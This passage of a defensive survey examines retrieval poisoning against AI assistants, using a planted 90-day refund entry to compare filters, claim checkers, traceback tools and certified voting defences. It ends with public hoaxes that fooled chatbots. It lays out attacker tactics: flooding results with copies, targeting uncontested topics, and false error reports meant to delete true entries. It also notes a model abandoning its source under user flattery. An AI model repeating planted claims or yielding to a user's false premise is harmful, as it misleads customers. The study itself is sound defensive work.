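On the mixture, the poison probability alone caught eight of the 15, with two false alarms. The Trust Index, which combines the signals, raised no false alarms but caught only two without the extra factor and six with it. Factuality alone caught none, since a planted document fully supports an answer that repeats it. For the documents with swaps, the poison probability *P* averaged about 0.32. If *F* and *C* were both 0.9, the Trust Index *T* would be 0.36 + 0.315 + 0.17 = 0.845, well above the threshold.

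Results on other material were weaker. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, accuracy was 73%, 12 points worse than trusting everything. Giri and colleagues also tried the tool on 40 rules for writing secure software. It again caught every inserted instruction, but no contradictions or subtle changes. It caught 58% of swaps, apparently because an altered value clashed with related rules. The reported rates work out to seven of 12 swaps caught and 17 false alarms among 68 clean samples, so more than two-thirds of its warnings were wrong.

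### False alarms and delays

Researchers choose different attacks, batch sizes and thresholds, so false-positive rates from separate studies are hard to compare. Kumar and Sahaym ran several filters on the same candidate passages from four collections, using an ordinary desktop processor:

| Filter | Clean passages flagged | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% | 0.50 s |
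| RAGuard chunk filter | 9.8% | 0.49 s |
| TrustRAG, clustering step only | 24.4% | 0.13 s |
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
| Contradictions between passages | 42.0% | 7.26 s |

The contradiction check is modelled on ReliabilityRAG. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes ReliabilityRAG as finding pairs of passages that contradict each other and keeping a set without such pairs. The check's false-positive rate may be high because, as Giri and colleagues noticed, the model they used to detect contradictions gave scores of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts.

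Their own tool added about 14.7 seconds per question, and they expect a graphics processor to cut this to under two seconds. RAGuard-ZKIP needs six model answers per question, though a company that runs its own model can process most of them at once. Filters that compare embeddings are much faster, but they are poor at detecting whether a number is right.

### The changed refund entry

None of these researchers tested a company policy with one altered number. The way each filter works suggests roughly what would happen at the help desk:

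| Filter | One 90-day entry, retrieved with the true entry | Five reworded copies of the 90-day entry |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard chunk filter | Treats both entries alike | Probably misses them |
| TrustRAG, clustering step | May remove both as a suspicious pair | Could remove them, perhaps with the true entry |
| RAGDefender | May remove either entry or both | Could remove them, perhaps with the true entry |
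| GuardRAG | Keeps both, or drops the lower-ranked one as a copy | Could remove them, perhaps with the true entry |
| TRIS | Probably keeps or removes both together | Probably treats them like the true entry |
| RAGuard-ZKIP | Could remove either entry | Misses them, as the other copies support the same answer |
| Trust Index | Might notice the contradiction | Might notice the contradiction |

The clustering filters could catch an attacker who plants many copies, but they may miss a single altered entry because the passage it most resembles is the true one. GuardRAG's first step treats passages with a similarity of 0.98 or more as copies and keeps the one that ranks higher, so it could delete the true 30-day entry and leave the altered 90-day one.

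A filter that compares the passages' claims has the best chance of finding a single changed entry, as the partial success with secure-coding rules suggests. It would still need a date, a source flag or a reviewer to decide which entry to remove.

If the batch lacked the 30-day entry, that comparison would be impossible. The planted entry would read normally, match the question as well as the true one did and give the model a clear answer. All of these filters except perhaps RAGuard-ZKIP would probably let it through. RAGuard-ZKIP might remove it for being the only passage that answers the question, but it might have removed the true entry for the same reason.

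## Tests of checks on the finished answer

A help desk can also check the finished answer before the customer sees it, usually by comparing each claim with the retrieved passages. This can catch claims that the model made up, which are still common. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for summaries of supplied text, on which the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. But this method can't catch a false claim that the model copied accurately from a planted entry. For that, the help desk needs a second source or someone who reports the error.

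### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the assistant tells a customer: "You have 90 days to claim a refund. You need your receipt. The money arrives within five working days." The search returned the planted entry, which gives the false 90-day limit and also mentions the receipt. No passage gives the arrival time, although five working days happens to be right.

A typical check works like this:

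1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Find the passage that best matches each claim.
3. Test whether that passage entails the claim.
4. Mark or remove the claims that fail.

*WinSyn* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating company assistants, has a language model do the first three steps and then calculate a score:

Score = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

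For the refund answer, the check would give these results:

| Claim | Best passage | Entailed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have 90 days | Planted entry | Yes | Stays, with a citation |
| They need a receipt | Planted entry | Yes | Stays, with a citation |
| The money arrives within five working days | None | No | Removed |

The answer scores 2/3. Once the software removes the third claim, the score rises to 1. The check has deleted a true statement and kept the false one, whose citation is accurate because the planted entry does contain "90 days".

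The score would not change if the true entry were also retrieved, because one supporting passage is enough, as it is in Google Cloud's checker. A help desk could add a step that looks for passages contradicting each claim. That step would reveal the conflict with the 30-day entry but would not show which entry is right.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses a stricter citation check, which compares each claim only with the source the assistant cited for it. The paper warns that an assistant can still score well while citing the wrong sources.

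### Support and truth are separate questions

A claim can pass or fail on support and on truth independently, which gives four cases:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **A passage supports it** | "You need your receipt": the check rightly keeps it | "You have 90 days": the check wrongly keeps it |
| **No passage supports it** | "The money arrives within five working days": the check removes a true claim | "You also get a 10% voucher", which the model made up: the check rightly removes it |

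Reasoning with unsupported steps can often reach a correct answer. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), people labeled each step of models' written reasoning about supplied documents. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right final answer. The researchers chose chains on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share may be different in ordinary use.

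*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, a study from September 2026, shows how to score the two questions separately. It gave 11 small models a summary of a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, with computed figures such as the number of residents. It then split their answers into claims and labelled each one twice: whether it came from the summary or from elsewhere, and whether it was right. An invented passage about Paris illustrates the labels:

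| | Right | Wrong or unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **From the summary** | There are 8,440 residents | There are over 90 restaurants (the summary lists 79) |
| **From elsewhere** | The area is a lively part of the Marais | There are three metro stations (the summary doesn't mention transport) |

The restaurant and metro claims are both wrong. In one case the model misread its source, and in the other it added information that wasn't in the source, so a single accuracy score would hide what needs fixing.

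The study also tested whether models stick to their source when a user contradicts it. Llama 3.1 8B correctly stated in two answers that the Chicago summary listed no supermarket. When the user then praised the nearby supermarkets, the model agreed in eight of ten runs.

Labelling the claims takes some judgement. A person and a language model gave the same label to 85.0% of 2,203 claims. Their disagreements were often about whether a general remark, such as one about what convenience stores sell, came from the summary or from the model's own knowledge.

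As it stands, this method would not catch the 90-day claim, because the study treats the summary as true. If someone had changed the number of restaurants from 79 to 190, the study would have marked a model right for repeating "190". To use the method on planted entries, researchers would have to check the claims taken from the source against a separate record.

### How well checkers find unsupported claims

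In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) compared several checkers on the same sentences from three benchmarks. RAGTruth contains summaries and answers in which people marked the unsupported text, TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions. The figures are AUROCs for telling unsupported sentences from supported ones.

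| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with and without the passages | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| General entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| ContextCite, which removes passages to see which ones mattered | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| AlignScore, trained to check support | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck, trained to check support | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
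| Language model as judge, with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The method in the first row needs no special training. It measures how much the passages raise the probability of each token in a sentence:

Gap = average of [log P(token, with passages) − log P(token, without passages)]

A small gap is suspicious because it suggests that the sentence didn't depend on the passages. With a small model, this method needs about 1/47 as much computing power as the judge and has an AUROC of 0.717 on RAGTruth. MiniCheck needs only about 1.7 times as much computing power as this method and is far more accurate, so it looks like the better choice for a help desk that can run it.

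The gap would make the false refund period look well grounded. Suppose a model gives "90" a probability of 0.9 with the planted entry and 0.05 without it. The gap for that token is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, a strong sign that the answer came from a passage. Bouke acknowledges that the method doesn't flag a sentence that faithfully repeats a wrong passage.

The largest of these tests is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it catches. Hobbs and Hinson's company built a checker that combines three language models and scored 79.5%, level with the best system on the leaderboard. Two of its three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones, so even a good checker can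 miss a third of the errors.

Checkers can also disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported and a language model judge flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both.

Three language model judges did better in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), agreeing with a human annotator on 90 to 95% of 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims, and GPT-5.2 missed one. But the sample was small, and only one person labelled it.

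Numbers attributed to the wrong source seem to be harder to catch. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A checker based on Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 53 claims that people could not trace to the stated source. Requiring claims to pass a fixed, rule-based check as well worked much better. In a separate test set, 51 of the 52 claims accepted this way were traceable. But the combination accepted only about 54% of the traceable claims, so a help desk that used it as a filter would lose many good answers.

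These tests all measure whether checkers detect unsupported claims. A better checker would be more likely to catch the made-up voucher, but it would also be more confident that the planted entry supports "90 days".

### Checking against an independent source

To find out whether a supported claim is true, the software has to look beyond the sources the assistant used. It can turn each claim into a search of a separate collection and compare the results with the claim. For the refund period, this might be the legal team's signed policies. The attacker must not be able to write to that collection, or the same false rule could appear in both places.

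None of these researchers tested an independent source against planted entries. The closest evidence comes from ordinary fact-checking. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 real claims with evidence that human fact-checkers had collected, mixed with material about other claims. The models had to choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence.

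They also tested a procedure in which two model roles propose quotations as evidence, software checks that the quotations are real, and a third model role judges what each one establishes. The procedure then applies a fixed rule to give a verdict or abstain.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading by a model with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One reading by a model with 27 billion parameters from the same family | 156 |
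| Majority vote of five readings by the smaller model | 196 |
| Procedure with several roles | 153–164 |
| Smaller model, overruled whenever that procedure reached a verdict | 195 |

The larger model did worse because it declined to decide much more often. Voting and the procedure with several roles each added about ten correct verdicts and used roughly five model calls per claim. That seems a modest gain for the extra calls, and even the best method was right only 65% of the time when given the evidence. Many of these claims were probably harder to judge than a refund period, which the model could compare with the signed policy.

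Checking claims is harder when the system must also find the evidence. In an earlier comparison by the same team, the system had to retrieve archived web pages for each claim. The procedure with several roles needed 12 to 13 times as many model calls as a single reading and judged three fewer claims per hundred correctly. Even the single reading was right less often than a system that always gave the same verdict.

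Overall accuracy may also overstate how well a checker handles the most important claim. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. In the refund answer, "90 days" is the direct answer and the receipt is a supplementary detail.

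A second source adds little if it copied the first. Suppose a reseller's website also lists 90 days. If the odds that the rule is true start out even and each independent source multiplies them by four, two independent sources raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the reseller copied the planted entry, there is only one source, and the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80%.

Hobbs and Hinson's checker has a rule that evidence with a shared origin counts only once. The shared origin is hard to recognise when the reseller has reworded the text and doesn't say where it came from. Their benchmark run can't show how well the rule handles copied web pages, because they switched off the checker's web search and used only the supplied documents.

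For many company rules, no other source exists. The checker should then abstain, but it may still give a verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied only evidence about other claims, their methods still reached a verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since the models could have learned well-known facts in training, but a model is unlikely to have learned a private refund rule. An assistant that abstained whenever it lacked a second source would also refuse many ordinary questions. A help desk could avoid this for its most important rules by keeping approved copies of them outside the knowledge base.

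### Tracing a reported error

If the false answer reaches a customer and someone reports it, the help desk learns that "90 days" is wrong. Two tools use such a report to search for the passages responsible.

The first is RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. It retrieves the top five passages for the reported question.
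2. For each passage, it asks a language model whether the text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.
3. It sets aside every passage that gets a "yes" and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found five passages that got a "no".

This should work well on the refund entries. Only the planted one leads to the answer "90 days", so the tool can separate two passages that most filters can barely distinguish.

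The second tool, RAGOrigin, comes from Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It ranks passages by similarity to the question and has a model answer from the first five, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half of these groups no longer produce the wrong answer. If the first group gives "90 days" and the second doesn't, the tool has ten suspects. Each gets this score:

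Responsibility = (*E* + *S* + *G*) / 3

*E* is the passage's similarity to the question, *S* is how well the passage helps a model predict the question's wording, and *G* is how well it helps a model predict the wrong answer. The tool puts all three on a common scale, averages them, and sorts the suspect passages into two clusters by score. It labels the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

The RAGOrigin team compared both tools on 100 reported errors for each of nine attacks. These are the results on Natural Questions:

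| Type of attack | RAGForensics: false positives / misses | RAGOrigin: false positives / misses |
|---|---|---|
| Five attacks that plant a false answer | 4–5% / 0–1% | 0–3% / 0% |
| Four attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer | 0–2% / 61–80% | 0–1% / 0% |

RAGForensics fails on the second type because those passages contain instructions that mislead the model judging them. For false answers, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin are almost equally good. In its developers' tests on three question collections, RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

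The RAGOrigin team also tested the tool against attackers who knew how it worked and added harmless text, text about another question or optimised strings to their passages. On Natural Questions, the tool still missed almost none of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean ones.

These error rates may not hold for a changed refund entry. Kumar and Sahaym found the exact target question in all 500 planted texts they examined from RAGOrigin's tests, and in none of 9,500 clean ones. RAGForensics's main tests also used passages that contained the question, and neither tool's team repeated its tests without it. This matters more for RAGOrigin, because two of its three signals measure how closely a passage matches the question. The true refund entry would score as high as the planted one on both, so RAGOrigin might put them in the same cluster and recommend deleting both.

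Some wrong answers are not caused by a planted passage, but RAGOrigin's clustering would normally still label at least one passage as planted. RAGOrigin therefore suggests first asking the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from its training. This check identified 97% of such errors in the paper's test, though it would not recognise an honest but outdated refund entry.

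Both tools also depend on someone noticing the error. A customer who hears "90 days" has no reason to complain until the company rejects a claim on day 60, and by then other customers may have relied on the same answer. Attackers can abuse the reports too. If an attacker reports the correct answer, "30 days", as wrong, the tool will trace it to the true entry. The RAGOrigin paper acknowledges this risk and recommends that a person verify reports before anything is deleted.

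## Mathematical guarantees and their assumptions

Most of the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a new attack can make them outdated. A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem if its assumptions hold. The main assumption is usually that only a few of the passages the model reads are false.

### A vote on the refund period

Suppose the help desk's search returns ten passages, and the model answers the refund question from each one separately. Seven answers are "30 days", two are "90 days", and one passage doesn't mention refunds. The majority answer is 30 days, with a lead of five votes.

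An attacker now replaces *k* of the passages with any text they like. The most damaging move is to turn a 30-day vote into a 90-day vote, which cuts the lead by two. The lead is therefore at least 5 − 2*k*:

| Passages replaced (*k*) | Worst case, 30 days against 90 days | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7–2 | 5 |
| 1 | 6–3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5–4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4–5 | −1 |

The answer "30 days" is certain to win if the attacker replaces one or two passages. An attacker who replaces three of the 30-day passages can win. The wording of the planted text makes no difference, because each passage counts as only one vote, however persuasive it is.

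The help desk can also work backwards from a result. If it sees a 7–2 vote and is sure that at most two of the ten passages are planted, it knows that the clean passages alone would have produced the same winner. But the vote doesn't show how many passages are planted, so the help desk has to get that limit from somewhere else.

### RobustRAG

Voting is easy when the answers are multiple-choice. In free text, "30 days" and "a month from delivery" may be the same vote, and software has to recognise that. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG to deal with this. Its keyword version works as follows:

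1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says "I don't know".
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It drops the keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

Another version combines the answers while the model is writing. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when given each passage separately. No probability exceeds 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

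The guarantee applies to one question at a time. Given the clean passages for that question and a maximum number of planted ones, the answer's score will be at least τ, whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank. This holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. For a question with one right answer, τ is 1 if the method can prove that every such attack leaves the answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

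To find τ for the keyword version, a program works out which keyword lists the attacker could produce. Suppose a keyword must appear in three answers to survive and the attacker adds one passage. A keyword in three or more of the remaining clean answers always survives, one in exactly two survives only if the answer from the attacker's passage includes it, and one in fewer than two is always dropped. At the help desk, "30" always survives, but two clean passages already support "90", so the attacker can get "90" onto the list too. The program has the model answer from every possible list and takes the lowest score as τ.

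This calculation needs the clean passages and the correct answer, so researchers can use it to measure the defence, but a help desk can't use it to certify the answer to a new question. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which τ is 1. These are the results with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. Biographies have a quality score out of 100 instead of an accuracy figure.

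| Task | Llama 2 7B: no defence, no attack | Llama 2 7B: RobustRAG, no attack | Llama 2 7B: certified | GPT-3.5: no defence, no attack | GPT-3.5: RobustRAG, no attack | GPT-3.5: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice (plain vote) | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| News questions, short answers (keywords) | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
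| Natural Questions (keywords) | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |
| Biographies (keywords) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

About a third of the short-answer questions are certified, meaning that no single planted passage can make the answer wrong. The other questions are not necessarily vulnerable. When Xiang and colleagues planted false text, Llama 2 with the keyword version still answered 64% of the short-answer news questions correctly, although only 34% were certified. The gap means either that stronger attacks exist or that the proof is too cautious.

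The scoring is also lenient. A short answer counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, so "30 days, or 90 days according to other sources" would pass.

Certified accuracy depends on what the attacker can do. Adding a passage pushes out the lowest-ranked clean one, but an attacker who can overwrite passages can destroy the most useful one. With another model, Mistral 7B, certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on the multiple-choice questions and from 38% to 28% on the short-answer questions when the attacker could overwrite a passage. Certified accuracy reached zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

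### ReliabilityRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) selects the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. The model first answers from each passage separately, and the software discards any passage for which the answer is "I don't know". A smaller model then checks every pair of remaining answers for contradictions.

Suppose the help desk's search returns these five entries:

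| Rank | Entry | Answer | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy page | 30 days | 3, 5 |
| 2 | FAQ | 30 days | 3, 5 |
| 3 | Contractor's entry (planted) | 90 days | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | Email template | 30 days | 3, 5 |
| 5 | Forum post (planted) | 90 days | 1, 2, 4 |

The largest set without links is 1, 2 and 4, so the model writes its final answer from the full text of those entries. If the email template were missing, 1 and 2 would tie with 3 and 5. The software breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked entries, so it would choose 1 and 2. This rule helps if attackers struggle to get their entries ranked highly, as on a good search engine, but if a planted entry ranked first, it would choose the false pair.

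If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the method always selects exactly the clean ones. The clean passages agree with each other, so they form a consistent set that contains more than half of the total. Any consistent set with a planted passage must leave out every clean one, so it is smaller.

Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect detector. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the detector's error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting a planted passage shrinks towards zero as the number of passages grows. The theorem doesn't give a probability for any particular number of passages. Its limits on the detector's errors are:

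False contradictions between clean answers < μ / *m*

Missed contradictions between a clean and a planted answer < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) / ((1 + δ)*em*)

Here *m* is the number of clean passages, *e* is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a small constant. With 16 clean passages and μ = ¼, the guarantee requires the detector to report false contradictions in fewer than 1.6% of clean pairs, but allows it to miss just under 25% of real contradictions. With 40 clean passages, the limit on false contradictions falls to 0.6%. That limit seems hard to meet, since the paper's detector is 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, although these figures don't measure the two kinds of error separately.

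The method may be more robust than the theorem suggests. In simulations with 5% false contradictions and up to 40% missed ones, planted passages rarely entered the largest set until more than about three of ten passages, or seven of 20, were planted.

Kumar and Sahaym's version of this check did much worse. It missed 87 to 94% of PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions and flagged many clean ones. PoisonedRAG plants five passages that agree with each other, so they may often have formed the largest set.

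### The price in accuracy and time

Shen and colleagues compared both methods on the same questions with GPT-4o-mini. In each pair, the first figure is the result without an attack, and the second is the result with a false passage placed first among the ten passages. Biography scores are again out of 100.

| System | News questions | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% / 45% | 66.6% / 58.6% | 81.0 / 75.2 |
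| RobustRAG, keyword version | 71% / 67% | 60.4% / 58.0% | 61.2 / 60.9 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% / 70% | 66.0% / 64.2% | 80.1 / 79.3 |

RobustRAG lowered ordinary accuracy by about six points on both sets of questions and by 20 points on biographies, where a list of keywords loses most of the content. On Natural Questions under attack, it did no better than no defence. ReliabilityRAG lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point or less. Another drawback is that defences can introduce planted answers as well as prevent them, as Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected*.

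Both methods have the model answer separately from each passage, but each answer requires reading only one passage, and a graphics processor can process them in parallel. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten passages and Mistral 7B. A customer would hardly notice that delay, but the help desk would pay for the extra computing.

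### When too many of the passages are false

A search that returns ten passages may return only two or three useful ones. In the three question sets that Shen and colleagues used, 19 to 31% of the fetched documents contained the true answer. If three passages support "30 days" and the other seven don't contain an answer, replacing two of the three with passages that support "90 days" gives the false answer more support.

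Their own tests show how much this matters. For larger searches, they have a version that draws 20 random pairs from the top 50 passages, with higher ranks more likely. It answers from each pair and looks for the largest consistent group of answers. The top passage has about 10% of the weight, so a pair avoids it with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If the top passage is the only planted one, the chance that fewer than half of the pairs are clean is at most:

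exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.02

Yet an attack passage containing an instruction to give a false answer ended up in the final selection for 61.4% of the questions when it was placed at the top. At rank 50, it was selected for only 0.8%. The first result doesn't disprove the theorem, which counts only relevant passages. Most of the clean passages were irrelevant, so once the software had discarded the "I don't know" answers, the attack passage made up a much larger share of what remained.

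An attacker can also fill the search results with planted passages. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, planted ten passages per target question in a store of 100,000 documents. These took up all ten search results, and the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets. A vote among such results would be unanimous for the planted claim. The number of planted passages an attacker needs depends on how many passages the search returns, not on the size of the store.

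Some guarantees fail well before half of the passages are planted. PRA-RAG (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares all subsets of *n* passages, and its guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted text. Ten passages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are planted but only 21 if three are. With subsets of three, two planted passages already violate the requirement, because only 56 of the 120 subsets are clean.

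PRA-RAG guarantees a limit on how far planted text can shift the combined embedding of the selected passages, but this is also less useful than a guarantee that the answer is correct. The two refund entries have almost the same embedding, so a small shift could still change the answer from "30 days" to "90 days".

### Copied text

The vote counts every passage separately, even when several come from the same source, but the help desk needs a count of independent sources. Suppose the seven 30-day passages all come from one policy page, which software copies into the FAQ, the email templates and the product pages. An attacker who edits that page once replaces all seven passages and changes their votes, so the calculation for *k* = 1 doesn't apply.

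Entries that nobody planted can also produce a wrong answer. If the company shortened its refund period last month but updated only two of its nine entries, the vote is 7–2 for the old rule. A guarantee that two planted passages can't change this result would still hold, but the answer would be outdated.

Copies pose a further problem for ReliabilityRAG, because its proof for an imperfect detector assumes that the detector's errors on different pairs are independent. If the detector misses the contradiction between one planted entry and the policy page, it will probably miss it in every copy.

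### Questions that need several passages

Suppose a customer bought a coat on 20 December and wants to return it on 25 January. One passage says that customers have 30 days to return an item. Another says that the period starts on 2 January for December purchases. Together, they show that the customer is on day 23 and can still return the coat.

Read alone, the 30-day passage suggests that the customer is six days late. The December passage doesn't give the length of the period, so the model should say "I don't know". RobustRAG would therefore count only votes for "no", and ReliabilityRAG would discard the December passage before looking for contradictions, so both would get the answer wrong even without an attacker.

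RobustRAG can read passages in small groups, but when a question needs two passages, both must be in the same group. Larger groups also mean fewer votes. Ten passages read in pairs give five votes, and one planted passage can spoil a fifth of them. In tests on the short-answer news questions, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and they suggest first splitting harder ones into simpler questions.

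Reading passages separately may also help to explain why Korn's debate system so often failed to give an answer from a clean store.

### The planted page as the only source

If nine passages don't answer the question and the planted entry gives "90 days", the vote is 1–0. RobustRAG lowers its keyword threshold when few passages contain an answer, so that it can still answer questions about obscure facts, which would let "90 days" through. ReliabilityRAG would select a set containing only the planted entry. Requiring at least three votes would prevent this, but it would also block true rules that appear in only one entry. An attacker who can choose the topic has good reason to pick one that nobody else has written about.

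### Limits on detection

Reading the text more carefully can't always reveal which entry was planted. Suppose two companies' knowledge bases contain the same two refund entries, word for word. At one company, the rule is 30 days and someone planted the 90-day entry. At the other, the rule is 90 days and someone planted the 30-day entry. A detector that uses only the text receives the same input from both companies, so if it picks an entry, it picks the same one for both and is wrong for one of them, however good the model is. Xiang and colleagues likewise point out that if planted passages outnumber useful ones, even a person can't answer reliably from the passages alone.

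*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) models detection as a game in which the defender receives a clean set of passages and a corrupted set in random order, and must identify the corrupted one. A defender who guesses at random will be right half the time. A real filter's task is harder because it doesn't have both sets to compare.

*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) proposed a check that runs when documents enter the store and rejects any document that comes up for too many of a large set of test queries. This stops a document designed to appear in answers to everything. But the check let through the ten planted passages in Pathak and Sharma's later attack, because each matched only one question.

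They then proved a bound for any check that uses only the documents' embeddings and the test queries:

Share of attacks caught − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) between attacks and legitimate uploads is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.05, a check with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 6% of attacks.

The bound is a standard result, so its importance depends on whether TV is close to 0. To test this, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate uploads. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 4.2% of the attacks. Its AUROC against the most similar legitimate uploads was 0.46, about the same as guessing.

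The researchers made those legitimate uploads by moving the embeddings of real documents to the kind of position an attack would occupy. Against real documents in their natural positions, including those on niche topics, the classifier's AUROC was 1.00. The result is a good reason not to rely on embeddings alone at this stage, but it doesn't show that checking new documents is useless. One classifier's failure doesn't prove that every check would fail, and the bound doesn't cover checks of provenance.

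A different kind of detector, which looks for documents that match unusually many queries, can become less accurate as the number of planted documents grows. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports a perfect AUROC when planted documents made up at most 2% of the store. The average across five collections fell to 0.92 at 10% and 0.82 at 30%, because the planted documents shifted the detector's baseline for what is normal.

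The bound also does not rule out checks that use the questions customers ask. Pathak and Sharma built one that looks for groups of new documents that almost no questions retrieve except the one the attacker is targeting. It caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate. They acknowledge that it is weaker when many people ask the target question, and questions about the refund period are probably among the most common at a help desk.

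## Field tests of public assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided what the assistant could find. Public products such as ChatGPT search the open web, where anyone can publish a page. In 2026, journalists, fact-checkers and a company tested how these products handle false pages. One hoax fooled ChatGPT and Google within a day, but in a later audit, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories put to them.

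### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It ranked him first, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. The rest of the list mixed made-up people with real reporters who had given permission. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

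These answers must have come from live search, because no company trains and releases a new model in a day. The contest never happened, so the assistants could hardly have found the result anywhere but the planted page. It's less clear why Claude answered differently. It may have treated the page as unreliable, it may not have searched, or its search tool may have missed the page, which was new and on a little-visited website.

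Germain had picked a subject with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line. He also wrote a page about traffic police who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. When Kendra Pierre-Louis looked this up while interviewing him for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google's AI Overview described an officer in Miami who directed traffic with three hoops spinning.

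Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to imitate the hoax and failed. She published a page claiming she had won a later contest in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including blog posts and his own BBC article. He reported in that article that the claim was false, so if he is right, exposing the hoax may have helped it persist. But this was only one attempt, and her page may have failed for another reason.

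Companies use the same trick to sell products. Germain told Scientific American about a study of requests for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online.

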